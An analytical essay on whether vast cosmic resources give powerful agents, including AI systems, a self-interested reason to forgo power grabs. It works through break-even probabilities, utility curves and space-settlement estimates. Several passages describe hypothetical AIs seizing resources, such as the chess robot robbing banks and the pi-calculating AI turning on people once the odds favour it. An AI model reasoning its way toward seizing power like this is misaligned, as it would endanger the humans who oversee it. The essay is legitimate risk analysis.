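# Does cosmic abundance give powerful agents a selfish reason for restraint and impartiality?

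## The argument and its premises

The argument from cosmic abundance is about the self-interest of an agent, meaning anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a ruler, a state, a company or an AI system. Suppose the agent has some chance of taking everything, or nearly everything, by force or fraud. It could instead leave the others alone and accept a share of a total that will grow enormously. In the extreme case, the total will grow to the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Defenders of the argument think that accepting the share serves the agent's own goals better, and that an agent with a sensible view of the odds would choose it even without any kindness towards others.

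Restraint means declining to seize control or resources by force or fraud when one has some chance of succeeding. Its opposite is the power grab, an attempt to take all or nearly all control or resources against the will of others. Impartiality, which is far more demanding, means giving the interests of others the same weight as one's own, whoever they are and however weak. An agent can easily show restraint without impartiality, as a state does if it leaves its neighbours' land alone for a century but gives no weight to the interests of hungry foreigners.

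### Drexler's version

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for restraint in a talk at the 2018 EA Global conference in London. He began with two parties and a fixed stock of goods, where whatever one gains the other loses. If the stock grows by 50%, a party that takes 90% of it still leaves the other worse off than before. If it grows a thousandfold, one party could take a very large share and both would still end up far better off than they started. More importantly, the party tempted to grab has less reason to, because the extra gain from taking 90% instead of half looks small compared with the enormous gain that either outcome brings over today.

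The rest of Drexler's case is about risk. An attempt to take everything creates a conflict that would not otherwise exist, and that conflict can go badly for whoever starts it. Given this risk, he judged that the attempt has a negative expected gain. He concluded that it is best to aim for an outcome that looks at least reasonably fair to the other parties.

Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, repeated the argument in print and added two conditions. The parties have to understand the coming expansion before it arrives, because nobody holds back for the sake of wealth they don't foresee. They also have to face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold expansion amounts to about seventeen successive expansions of 50%. If the parties fight over each of those separately, every fight resembles the case in which greed is still advantageous, and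 they may never compare half of a vast total with 90% of it.

Drexler also grants that some desires fit the argument badly. Positional goods, which people value because they have more of them than others do, limit how far goals can align. He thinks growth softens this, because the rich can keep their lead while everybody lives well. He calls the desire for power over other people problematic and offers no such remedy for it. Finally, the parties need security, meaning that what one side holds must not endanger the other. Drexler believes unequal parties could achieve stable defences against each other, but he does not try to prove it there.

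### From restraint to impartiality

Some writers make a stronger claim, that an agent which treats everyone impartially, including the powerless, will satisfy its own desires better over the long run than one which does not. Drexler did not argue for this. He recommended an outcome that looks fair to the other parties in the game, meaning parties who adjust their policies to one another. An animal, or a people with no weapons and nothing to trade, may have no policy that anyone needs to adjust to. Generosity that takes few resources does not amount to impartiality either. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) uses the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for spending a minute share of total resources on others' wants when those wants take little to satisfy. An agent could practise this while weighting its own interests a million times more heavily than anyone else's.

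Spelled out, the full argument has six premises, which a reader can check in order against whatever agent is in question:

1. Resources are vast and stay abundant. The total is enormous by present standards, and the number of claimants does not grow until each of them is poor again.
2. Extra resources soon add little for this agent. Its main desires are resource-satiable, so that a limited amount fulfils them almost completely. They are not resource-hungry, which would mean that each further unit served them about as well as the last.
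3. A grab is risky or costly. It may fail, failure hurts, and even a victor may inherit a damaged world.
4. Peace can be relied on. An agent that holds back will actually receive its share and keep it. The threat here is a commitment problem: a deal better than fighting exists, but one side cannot be trusted to honour it later.
5. The far future counts in the decision. An agent that discounts heavily, counting a benefit for less the later it comes, may care more about a palace this year than about a galaxy in a million.
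6. Fair dealing covers the weak as well as the strong. Whatever makes it pay to deal fairly with a rival also makes it pay to deal fairly with someone who can neither help nor hurt.

The case for impartiality needs all six premises, including the one about the weak that the case for restraint doesn't need, so it can never be the more secure of the two. The premises can also hold to different degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, an agent that would gain a lot from extra resources may still hold back if a failed grab means death. Working out how much one premise can compensate for another takes a little decision theory.

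### What self-interest means here

The whole argument addresses agents that are instrumentally rational, meaning that they serve the desires they already have, whatever those are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this idea standard in the debate about AI. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show how little this requires of an agent's desires. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that when he plans, he is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Many people would call that preference crazy, but the man could still plan impeccably to satisfy it. Objecting that a tyrant's desires are shallow or vile therefore does not help, because the argument, if it works, has to work on him with the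 desires he already has.

Utility is a number that stands for how well an outcome serves an agent's desires. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a utility function as a weighting of outcomes by their desirability. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Omohundro thinks that capable agents will tend to maximise expected utility, since an agent that does not can lose resources for nothing. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts that arguments of this type establish it. He adds that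 an agent might simply be averse to seeking power, strongly enough to rule it out before calculating any expected utilities. The argument from abundance is meant for agents without such an aversion.

### The break-even probability

Let *S* be the utility of sharing, *W* the utility of a grab that succeeds and *F* the utility of a grab that fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the grab has an expected utility of *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Setting this equal to *S* and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability, the chance of success above which the grab is the better bet:

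$$p^* = \frac{S - F}{W - F}$$

The formula assumes that winning is better than sharing and that sharing is better than losing. The units don't matter because the formula uses only the gaps between outcomes.

If a failed grab is worth 0, a successful one 100 and a peaceful share 90, the break-even probability of success is 0.9. An agent with a 50% chance of success should therefore share, since grabbing has an expected value of only 50. If the peaceful share were worth only 40, the break-even probability would fall to 0.4 and the same agent should grab. If the share is worth 90 again but the others treat a failed grabber leniently, leaving it with an outcome worth 80, the break-even probability is (90 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 0.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer either course. It values its share as much as before, but it has lost most of its reason for restraint because failure is now punished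 much less.

A grab is worth attempting when the odds of success exceed the ratio of what the agent stands to lose to what it stands to gain. With 90 to lose and 10 to gain, the agent needs odds better than nine to one.

Most of the premises clearly affect one or more terms in the formula. Abundance raises *S*, because even a modest share of a huge total is worth a lot. Satiation brings *S* close to *W*. The dangers and damage of fighting lower *F*, *W* and *p*. Unreliable peace lowers *S*, because an agent that shares today may be robbed tomorrow. The agent's attitude to the far future affects all three utilities and can move the result either way. The premise about the weak does not fit in the formula, because it concerns who is included in the sharing, and the formula takes the sharing as given.

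In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that whether a powerful AI system would turn on people depends mainly on the same three quantities: what it expects from cooperation, from successful aggression and from failure. He suggested that if nobody can build completely safe AI systems, it may still help to build ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what such a system gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning. Both measures bring *S* closer to *W*.

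### The opposing default

Much of the literature on AI risk starts from the idea that almost any goal goes better with more resources, which suggests a reason against restraint. Omohundro (2008) stated this idea early on in *The Basic AI Drives*. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applies it to a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. The robot can use more computing power, and money for books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to act quickly, because whoever reaches a resource first can keep others away from it. Where other agents already hold resources, the robot has a motive to get them by trade or theft, whichever works.

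Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. He argued that even an agent with modest wants would not necessarily stop at a modest level. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, then spend further resources on checking the count, and then on checking the check. Each check is much less useful than the last, but the machine carries on as long as nothing better competes for its effort. Once someone can build a probe that copies itself, a single launch is enough to acquire most of the reachable universe, so even a trivial benefit justifies the expansion. On this view, satiation will stop an agent only if expanding further also has some downside for it.

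*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts this idea into a small mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions and gives a single agent a utility for the state of each. People live in one region, and the agent does not care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent can extract resources from that region without permanent loss, and can use them to do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every optimal plan includes extracting some. The result holds even if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere outweighs that concern. They are replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They answer that abundance elsewhere is not enough to support this claim. One would have to show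 that an agent would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth, where every square metre of land receives something like ten million joules of sunlight a day.

That is a good answer to Tipler but a weaker one to Drexler, because Drexler does not rely on abundance alone. The agent in the model runs no risk of losing a war. It can predict what its actions will do and nobody threatens to destroy it, so it acts on any net gain, however small. In terms of the break-even probability, *p* is 1. No finite amount of abundance restrains an agent that is certain to win if it values winning even slightly more than sharing.

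The two arguments have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Both are compatible with the claims that extra resources are nearly always worth something and that an agent should collect resources that belong to nobody, which is no breach of restraint. They differ on how large the prize is relative to the stake and how good the agent's chances are. Tarsney draws the boundary in almost the same place. He argues that absolute or near-absolute power will tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious downsides. Drexler in effect argues that abundance and the danger of conflict make both exceptions hold.

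Whether the premises are true depends heavily on the agent. Tarsney contrasts agents that are easy to please, which find most outcomes close to the best, with agents that are hard to please, which find most outcomes close to the worst. If a failed grab has utility 0 and a successful one has utility 1, the break-even probability of success equals the utility of sharing. That might be 0.999 for an agent that is easy to please but 0.01 for one that is hard to please, in which case even a gamble that is very unlikely to succeed makes sense. The convergence thesis does not settle which kind of agent one is dealing with. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, makes a related point about AI systems. What matters is whether more resources serve the goals that future systems will have, and those may not be typical of goals in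 general.

The chance of success needs the same scrutiny, and it can change while the desires stay fixed. An agent with a break-even probability of 99.9% should hold back if it has a 99% chance of winning, but strike if its chance rises to 99.95%. Bostrom had this sort of reversal in mind when he warned against relying on instrumental reasons for good conduct. His example is an AI system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It may cooperate with people as long as that yields the most digits. He wrote that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

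## How large the resources are and how long they stay abundant

People who argue from abundance assume different amounts of wealth. Drexler's example is a thousandfold expansion, which might be possible without leaving Earth. Others count on the resources of the whole solar system, or on everything that settlers from Earth could reach. These totals differ by many powers of ten, and the bigger ones require more technology and more luck.

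### Three scales

Energy is a rough common measure of resources. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, very roughly a ten-thousandth of what the planet's sunlight could supply. So wealth could grow a thousandfold on Earth even if energy use rose in step with it. The Sun gives off some thirty trillion times the power that people use now. The stars that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach together give off about $10^{20}$ times as much as the Sun.

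Abundance on Earth alone would require a lot of growth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that for 5% of the world economy to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year, the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, which takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years. At that pace, six doublings would take about two centuries, and the ten doublings needed for the full thousandfold expansion would take 350 years. Both are longer than a human lifetime, so for agents with ordinary lifespans, even the smallest version of the argument depends on growth speeding up. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks an economy of human-level machine minds could double every year or even every month.

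Using the solar system requires machines that can build more machines. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how such machines might take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. It assumes that a third of the sunlight collected becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy is used to throw material into space, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Each batch of collectors powers the removal of more material, so the work speeds up exponentially and takes 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four. The exact inputs hardly matter as long as this feedback runs, but the plan depends on full automation. Armstrong and Sandberg simply assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task they can perform.

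### How many stars, and how many lives

Bostrom and colleagues put the cosmic endowment at $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ stars, a range that goes back to Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations for self-replicating probes travelling between galaxies. A probe lands on an asteroid or planet in a new galaxy, builds solar collectors and factories from the material there, and launches copies of itself at the galaxy's other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicating part weighs 30 grams, noting that an acorn can weigh one gram and still produce an oak. The whole probe is far heavier at launch, mostly because of the fuel it needs for braking.

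Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant ones out of reach. Probes launched now could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or about 4.1 billion at 99% of the speed of light. A typical galaxy has tens of billions of stars, so these two speeds give roughly the bottom and top of the range.

Ord's estimate is higher, at $10^{21}$ to $10^{23}$ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, but he counts everything that light could reach. He also points out that expansion gradually slows a coasting craft, which can halve the distance it covers compared with one that stops to refuel and speeds up again. The reachable volume rises with the cube of the speed, so probes that never exceeded a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light could. Still, even the low end of Bostrom and colleagues' range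 is more than a hundred million stars for each person now alive.

The same literature often gives the endowment in lives. Bostrom's *How big is the cosmic endowment* (2014), an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, assumes that a tenth of the stars have a planet that people could live on, perhaps after some engineering, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living for a century. That makes $10^{16}$ lives per planet, and with $10^{20}$ stars the total is $10^{35}$. For human minds running on computers, Bostrom gets $10^{58}$ lives. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he bases this on an estimate that the endowment could support at least $10^{85}$ computational operations. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, reports both totals as minimums, though they are minimums for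 what is physically possible, not forecasts.

The figure of $10^{58}$ lives is a poor measure of wealth because it assumes that a vast population has already used everything up. Dividing the operations by the lives leaves $10^{27}$ for each, which on Bostrom's figures is just enough to run one human mind for one lifetime. A civilisation with that many people would have nothing to spare. The number of stars is a better guide to how much an agent might own, because it does not assume such a population.

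### What could make the total smaller

Some of the endowment may be useless. Ord notes that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. Estimates of the usable energy could also be too low, because stars will turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light, and a civilisation could get far more energy from the same material if it learned to drop it into black holes in a controlled way.

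Nobody has built the probes yet. Some of the difficulties can be overcome by using more energy. A speck of dust can destroy a probe at 99% of light speed, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 to each galaxy. If the copying machinery weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, launching the whole fleet could take as much as 11,400 years of the solar collectors' output instead of six hours at most, but that is still very little time on a cosmic scale. However, a probe also has to survive for millions of years between galaxies, brake, find raw materials and start building, and extra energy won't help if nobody can make a machine that does this.

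Bostrom and colleagues also assume that there are no other intelligent civilisations in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation and found that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. There is no sign that any did. Rivals may be very rare, which would leave the stars available to us, or such journeys may hardly ever succeed, which would put the stars out of our reach too. Seeing no other civilisations is also weaker evidence of their absence than it looks, since by Ord's calculation a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when the first light from it arrived.

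In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that the world is a computer simulation, and that whoever runs it might switch it off soon after superintelligent AI appears. The stars would then not be resources anyone could use. They assume that this is not so and don't discuss it further.

An agent can find the argument persuasive without being certain about any of this, but doubt weakens its reason for restraint. Suppose it values a peaceful share of an abundant future at 90 and a share of a world no richer than today's at 40, with victory worth 100 and failure worth 0 in both cases. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the abundance never arrives, sharing is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40, or 85, and the break-even probability of victory falls from 0.9 to 0.85. At a 50% chance, it falls to 0.65. The simulation worry probably matters less, because a victor would also get little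 from a world that is about to end.

### The physical cost of waiting

The reachable region is shrinking. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and under the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up. Ord calculates that a signal sent today can never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Waiting a year to send it reduces that limit by about one light year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach on average.

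Each year of delay loses a tiny share of the total. Taking one light year off a radius of 16.5 billion light years removes about one part in 5.5 billion of the volume, close to Ord's rounded figure of one part in 5 billion a year. A million years of delay loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These percentages are nearly the same for slower craft, down to about 2% of light speed. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to ours will remain reachable.

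So nobody has a good physical reason to hurry. Parties who spent a century negotiating over how to divide the stars would lose about one part in 50 million of them, which is small compared with almost anything they might gain by waiting. An agent rushing to seize space must be worried about rivals or its own lifespan.

These figures would change if the standard model were wrong about dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, and Ord considers that question open. If the acceleration faded enough, settlers could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies. He suspects that their share would still be finite, because in a large enough universe they would sooner or later meet other civilisations.

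### How quickly growth could use it up

A huge total does not guarantee each claimant a large share. The table shows how long demand for resources would take to reach each of the three totals if it kept doubling at a steady rate, either because there were more claimants or because each wanted more.

| Total | Multiple of present use | Doublings | Time at one per 35 years | Time at one per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
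| Thousandfold richer Earth | $10^3$ | 10 | 350 years | 10 years |
| Solar system | $3 \times 10^{13}$ | 45 | 1,600 years | 45 years |
| Reachable space | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 111 | 3,900 years | 111 years |

Going from one star to $10^{20}$ stars accounts for only 66 of the doublings in the last row. Those 66 doublings would take about 2,300 years at one every 35 years, or 66 years at one a year.

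Using resources more efficiently prolongs abundance only a little. In an extreme case that Ord discusses, a civilisation waits more than a trillion years for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the civilisation might in principle get about $10^{30}$ times as much computation out of the same energy. He treats this as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build computers that work in such cold. Even this gain is only about 100 doublings, or another 3,500 years of growth at the slower rate.

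The speed of light means the limit arrives much sooner. After *t* years, settlers can have spread through a sphere with a radius of at most *t* light years, so their resources grow roughly with the cube of time. The annual growth rate of those resources is then about 3/*t*, which keeps falling. A population that doubles every 35 years grows by about 2% a year, so after about 150 years it grows faster than its resources. For a population that doubles every year, this happens after a little over four years, about the time light takes to travel from the Sun to the nearest star.

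From then on, each claimant's share shrinks fast. Between the 500th and the 1,000th year of settlement, the settled volume can grow eightfold at most, while a population doubling every 35 years would grow about 20,000-fold. Each member's share would fall to about 1/2,500 of what it was. The figure of 2,300 years above is therefore far too high, because by then settlers could have explored only a small part of the Milky Way. Ord calculates that even at the speed of light, getting to half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years.

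Claimants may not multiply so quickly, but if they do, no amount of space can keep everyone rich.

### The race to the frontier

Settlers can also use up resources by competing to reach them first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a wave of settlement in which seeds land at "oases" around stars and grow into colonies, which launch new seeds at more distant stars. Each colony has some choice over how long it waits before launching, how many seeds it sends and how fast they fly. An important assumption is that nobody can enforce property rights over stars that no one has reached.

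Under that assumption, selection favors the fastest colonies. A colony that lingers to enjoy its star, or flies slowly to save fuel, falls behind the leading edge. After enough hops, the only colonies still at the edge are those with the highest average speed that anyone can sustain. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* describes the same pressure, with slow or reluctant colonists ending up outnumbered. Even if most settlers preferred to live well where they are, the colonies at the frontier would still be those that turned everything they found into more and faster seeds.

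Wei Dai, who read about the paper on a mailing list, asked whether only the borders would be damaged, since each region would concentrate its resources there and might leave its interior mostly alone. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but admitted that it would take a model to tell. If Dai is right, an agent with territory well behind the frontier could keep its wealth while others use theirs up.

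Armstrong and Sandberg's probes suggest another way to avoid this outcome. They fly straight to their targets and can reach every accessible star in two or three stages. Selection therefore acts over very few generations, and each launch uses so little that settlers don't need to strip a star system to supply it. *Space races*, a follow-up paper, draws this contrast with Hanson's model but cautions that Armstrong and Sandberg did not design their scheme for maximum speed, and that settlers competing with each other might behave differently. This seems right, because if two parties want the same unowned galaxy and the first to arrive gets it, even a tiny advantage in speed is worth a lot of fuel, although burning it adds nothing to the galaxy's resources. Direct flights also make the contest happen earlier, so much may depend on who launches first from home rather than on a race over thousands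 of generations at a distant frontier.

### Copied minds and limits on growth

A biological population needs decades to double, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds could multiply as fast as someone can copy them. A society might therefore fall abruptly into a Malthusian condition, in which average income drops to about what it takes to stay alive. They give the example of rich countries, which let people have as many children as they like and support the children when their parents can't. That arrangement would quickly collapse if some parents could make as many children as they wanted and kept doing so. Even if digital minds work for a living, their owners or creators may keep adding more of them until each earns only what it costs to run.

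One proposal is to control reproduction, for example by requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough wealth in advance to give it a decent life. While the economy kept growing, a society could also allow some creation without this funding, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. That limit would become strict over time because settlers can't reach new resources faster than light. After a thousand years of settlement, expansion adds at most 0.3% a year to the resources available, and after a million years it adds practically nothing. In the long run, each new mind must therefore live on a share that somebody else gives up.

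The way a society divides its wealth also matters. If every person gets an equal share, people can take resources from others without force or fraud by copying themselves. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same problem with votes. One of their solutions is to split the creator's vote between the creator and the new mind, so that a family line gains no votes by growing. The same rule for property would protect an agent that chose not to multiply. Its neighbours might make a trillion copies of themselves and live in poverty, but they would be dividing only their own galaxy. The agent's wealth would then depend less on how many neighbours it had than on whether they respected its property, and they might not if they were desperate.

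Hanson's race has a similar remedy, because it starts from the lack of enforceable claims to unsettled stars. If the parties agreed on who gets which galaxies before anyone launched, and could enforce the agreement, getting there faster would bring no extra territory. Hanson (2008) argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Enforcement would be difficult over such distances, because news of a violation a million light years away takes a million years to arrive, and any response takes at least as long again. Ord also worries that the values of distant settlements could drift away from the original aims. Builders of probes could try to put the rules into the probes, but this would help only if the rules survived all the copying.

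If these limits fail, an agent that shared will usually suffer more than one that took everything, because it has to live with neighbours who multiply and race, while the victor can forbid both. Unchecked growth therefore lowers the break-even probability, which gives a selfish agent that expects such growth more reason to seize power early. But to use distant galaxies, the victor still has to send settlers or machines there, and it may be unable to stop them from multiplying, competing or changing their aims once they arrive.

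## Whether further resources still matter to the agent

An agent that can expect a hundred million stars may still want the rest. How much it wants them depends on its utility curve, which describes how its utility rises with its resources.

### Drexler's two parties in numbers

Drexler made his two-party comparison with diagrams and gave no break-even probabilities. Those below follow from his set-up and one added assumption about failure. Each party starts with half a unit of resources. The total then grows to *T* units, which the parties can split equally, or one of them can try to take it all. If the attempt fails, that party is assumed to keep only its original half unit. This assumption is lenient, since losers often fare worse, but it isolates the effect of the curve.

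With logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources is worth the same. If the total doubles *n* times, sharing gives each party *n* doublings of what it had, and a successful grab gives the winner one more. A failed grab gives none. The break-even probability is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{\ln T}{\ln T + \ln 2} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Growth of 50% is a little over half a doubling, which gives a break-even probability of 37%. A thousandfold expansion is ten doublings, which gives 91%. Going from one star to $10^{20}$ stars is 66 doublings, which gives 98.5%. Other curves give very different results.

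| Utility of *x* units | Total grows by half | Thousandfold | $10^{20}$-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $x$ | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Square root: $\sqrt{x}$ | 31% | 70% | 71% |
| Logarithmic: $\ln x$ | 37% | 91% | 98.5% |
| Bounded: $x/(x+1)$ | 36% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

When the total grows by only half, all four agents have a reason to grab at even odds. When it grows a thousandfold, their incentives differ, and further growth hardly changes those of the linear and square-root agents. On the square-root curve, half the total is worth about 71% of the whole, however large the total is.

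Scale favours restraint only if the utility of a fixed share approaches the utility of the whole as the total grows. Logarithmic and bounded curves meet this condition. Linear curves and other curves of the form $x^a$ with *a* above zero don't. For a share *s*, the break-even probability on such a curve settles at $s^a$. This can be high if the curve is flat enough (93% with *a* = 0.1 and an equal split), but the agent is then restrained by the flatness of its curve, and adding more galaxies has no further effect.

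A bounded curve eventually meets the condition, but that may take more resources than the agent is offered. On the curve in the table, a single unit brings the agent halfway to complete satisfaction. If the agent needed a million units to get halfway, a thousandfold expansion would leave it on the steep early part of the curve, where it behaves like a linear agent with a break-even probability of 50%. The claim that a ruler will be content "at some point" therefore depends on how that point compares with the share on offer.

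The condition also assumes that the peaceful share grows along with the prize. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for paying AI systems to cooperate, considers a fixed payment instead. It concludes that an agent with unbounded utility will rebel if the possible prize is big enough, however much people offer. This applies to agents with logarithmic utility too. Suppose the peaceful offer is 500 units, half of a thousandfold expansion. If a victor would end up with all 1,000 units, the break-even probability is 91%. If a victor would end up with $10^{20}$ units while the peaceful offer stayed at 500, it would fall to 15%. Drexler's argument therefore does not cover an agent that is promised comfort on Earth while others keep the stars, unless the agent's utility levels off early.

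### Judging a windfall from the starting point

In a footnote, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the value of further wealth can fall off faster than logarithmic utility implies. In one scenario, someone with $100,000 a year to spend either stays at that level or goes up to $200,000. In the other, a windfall raises the figure to either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives the two doublings equal value, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first. He infers that how much a difference matters depends on the position from which the person looks at it.

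He is probably right about most people's preferences, but the argument doesn't depend on that inference. The windfall case has the same payoffs as the thousandfold case, where sharing yields 1,000 times the starting income and winning yields 2,000 times. Under plain logarithmic utility, trying to win breaks even only at a 91% chance of success. Even if the second doubling is worth as much as the first, it can be a poor reason to risk the roughly ten doublings that sharing provides.

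The preference doesn't show that the starting point matters, either. A fixed curve that flattens faster than the logarithm would also produce it. On the bounded curve in the table, with $100,000 as the unit, the first doubling is worth over 300 times as much as the second. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking people who already have $100 million a year how much they would risk for another $100 million. If they care about it only a little, the fixed curve is enough to explain the preference. If they care about it as much as they once cared about getting from $100,000 to $200,000, the starting point matters.

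That second answer would make lasting restraint less likely. An agent that judges gains relative to what it currently has will be glad to share at the start, when the second doubling looks trivial. Once it has grown used to its fortune, its neighbour's half will look like a doubling worth fighting for. With a fixed curve, growing rich doesn't change the agent's incentive to share, as long as a failed grab would still send it back to where it started. So the footnote strengthens the case for restraint at the start but weakens it at every later point, which is perhaps why Drexler insists that the parties must in effect face a single decision.

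Whether an agent should share or grab can depend on how much of the growth it considers. Suppose a logarithmic agent has a 60% chance of winning. If it considers the whole thousandfold expansion, it should share, because grabbing is better only when the chance of winning is above 91%. If it considers only the first 50% of growth and looks no further ahead, that threshold drops to 37%, so it should grab.

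### What people want from wealth

The shape of a real agent's curve is an empirical question. For people, the closest thing to a standard answer is a logarithmic curve. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) cites several studies in which well-being and life satisfaction rise with the logarithm of income. It also cites country-level research finding that wealthy nations are often past the point where using more resources adds much to well-being.

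If people's utility were logarithmic at every scale, they would pass the test. However, income studies cover a far smaller range than cosmic resources do. Going from $20,000 a year to $20 million takes ten doublings, and few people have ever experienced that. Going from one star to all the reachable ones takes 66, and nobody has data on whether the curve stays logarithmic, flattens or steepens over that range.

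The studies also measure how people feel, whereas utility in the break-even formula represents which gambles an agent would accept. Forethought makes a related point in warning against reading too much into utility curves, since a flat curve shows how an agent chooses between risks but not how hard it will work for the next dollar. Likewise, a billionaire may get no happier with a second billion and still risk the first to get it. His life satisfaction would then be a poor guide to how he would act if he had an army.

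Experiments in which people divide real money come a little closer. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In a dictator game, the second player can't refuse. According to studies that Vallstrom cites, players refuse unfair offers less often as the sum grows. But dictators also tend to give a smaller share, and so do proposers, although he notes conflicting evidence about proposers. In some experiments, people also become less reluctant to lie as the reward grows. So higher stakes seem to make the weaker party more willing to settle, as the argument from abundance predicts, but they also seem to make the stronger party less generous.

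Diminishing returns may be a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world, as Forethought suggests, but hardly anyone has had a realistic chance to try. The few who have were not a random sample, because rulers reach the top by wanting power more than their rivals do. An estimate of diminishing returns based on the general public therefore probably overstates how easily a ruler will be satisfied.

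A more direct test for a particular agent is to measure its break-even probability at several scales. The agent chooses between a secure half of some total and a gamble that gives it everything if it wins and returns it to its present position if it loses. The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which it would switch to the gamble. If this probability climbs towards certainty as the total grows, the agent is of the kind Drexler has in mind. If it levels off at 50% or 70%, a larger total will not make the agent more cautious. Hypothetical answers are easy to fake, and an agent that wants everything has a good reason to give modest ones, so past behaviour is better evidence. If a company keeps staking its whole business on becoming a monopoly when it could have a comfortable share of the market, that suggests its break-even probability is well short of certainty.

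The value of further resources to an agent also depends on how efficiently it can turn them into what it wants. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can always make one more with the same amount of resources, has linear utility in resources. If an agent instead wants to crack ever longer codes, and each extra digit doubles the work, its utility is linear in digits but logarithmic in computing power. It therefore passes the test even though it will always want to crack longer codes. Vallstrom points to similar diminishing returns in scientific research, where each advance tends to need more work than the last. An agent that wants knowledge may therefore be better to live alongside than one that wants to build monuments.

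### Desires that abundance does not satisfy

Some desires stay out of reach however much total resources grow, most clearly the desire for rank. Tyssedal (2024), in *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, models this desire with the stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation. Two hunters who hunt a stag together get 10 each. A hunter who hunts hares gets 4 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If the hunters care only about food, each does best by hunting the stag as long as the other does too. Tyssedal then supposes that each cares first about being ahead and considers food only to break ties. Each would now rather get 4 while the other gets nothing than have both get 10. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by hunting hares whatever the other does.

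Abundance does not change the choice for an agent that cares only about having more than its rivals. However large the total, an equal split is a tie, a successful grab puts the agent ahead, and a failed one puts it behind. Its break-even probability therefore depends on how much it values a tie compared with winning.

Concern with rank can also make the other party reject an unequal offer. Tyssedal considers two parties who start out equal and could both get richer from a joint project that either can veto. If both care enough about rank, they will agree only to an equal division, and would rather both stay poor than let one get ahead. Drexler's hope that growth will soften such rivalry fails with people who feel this way, but a party that needs their consent has a selfish reason to offer them equal terms.

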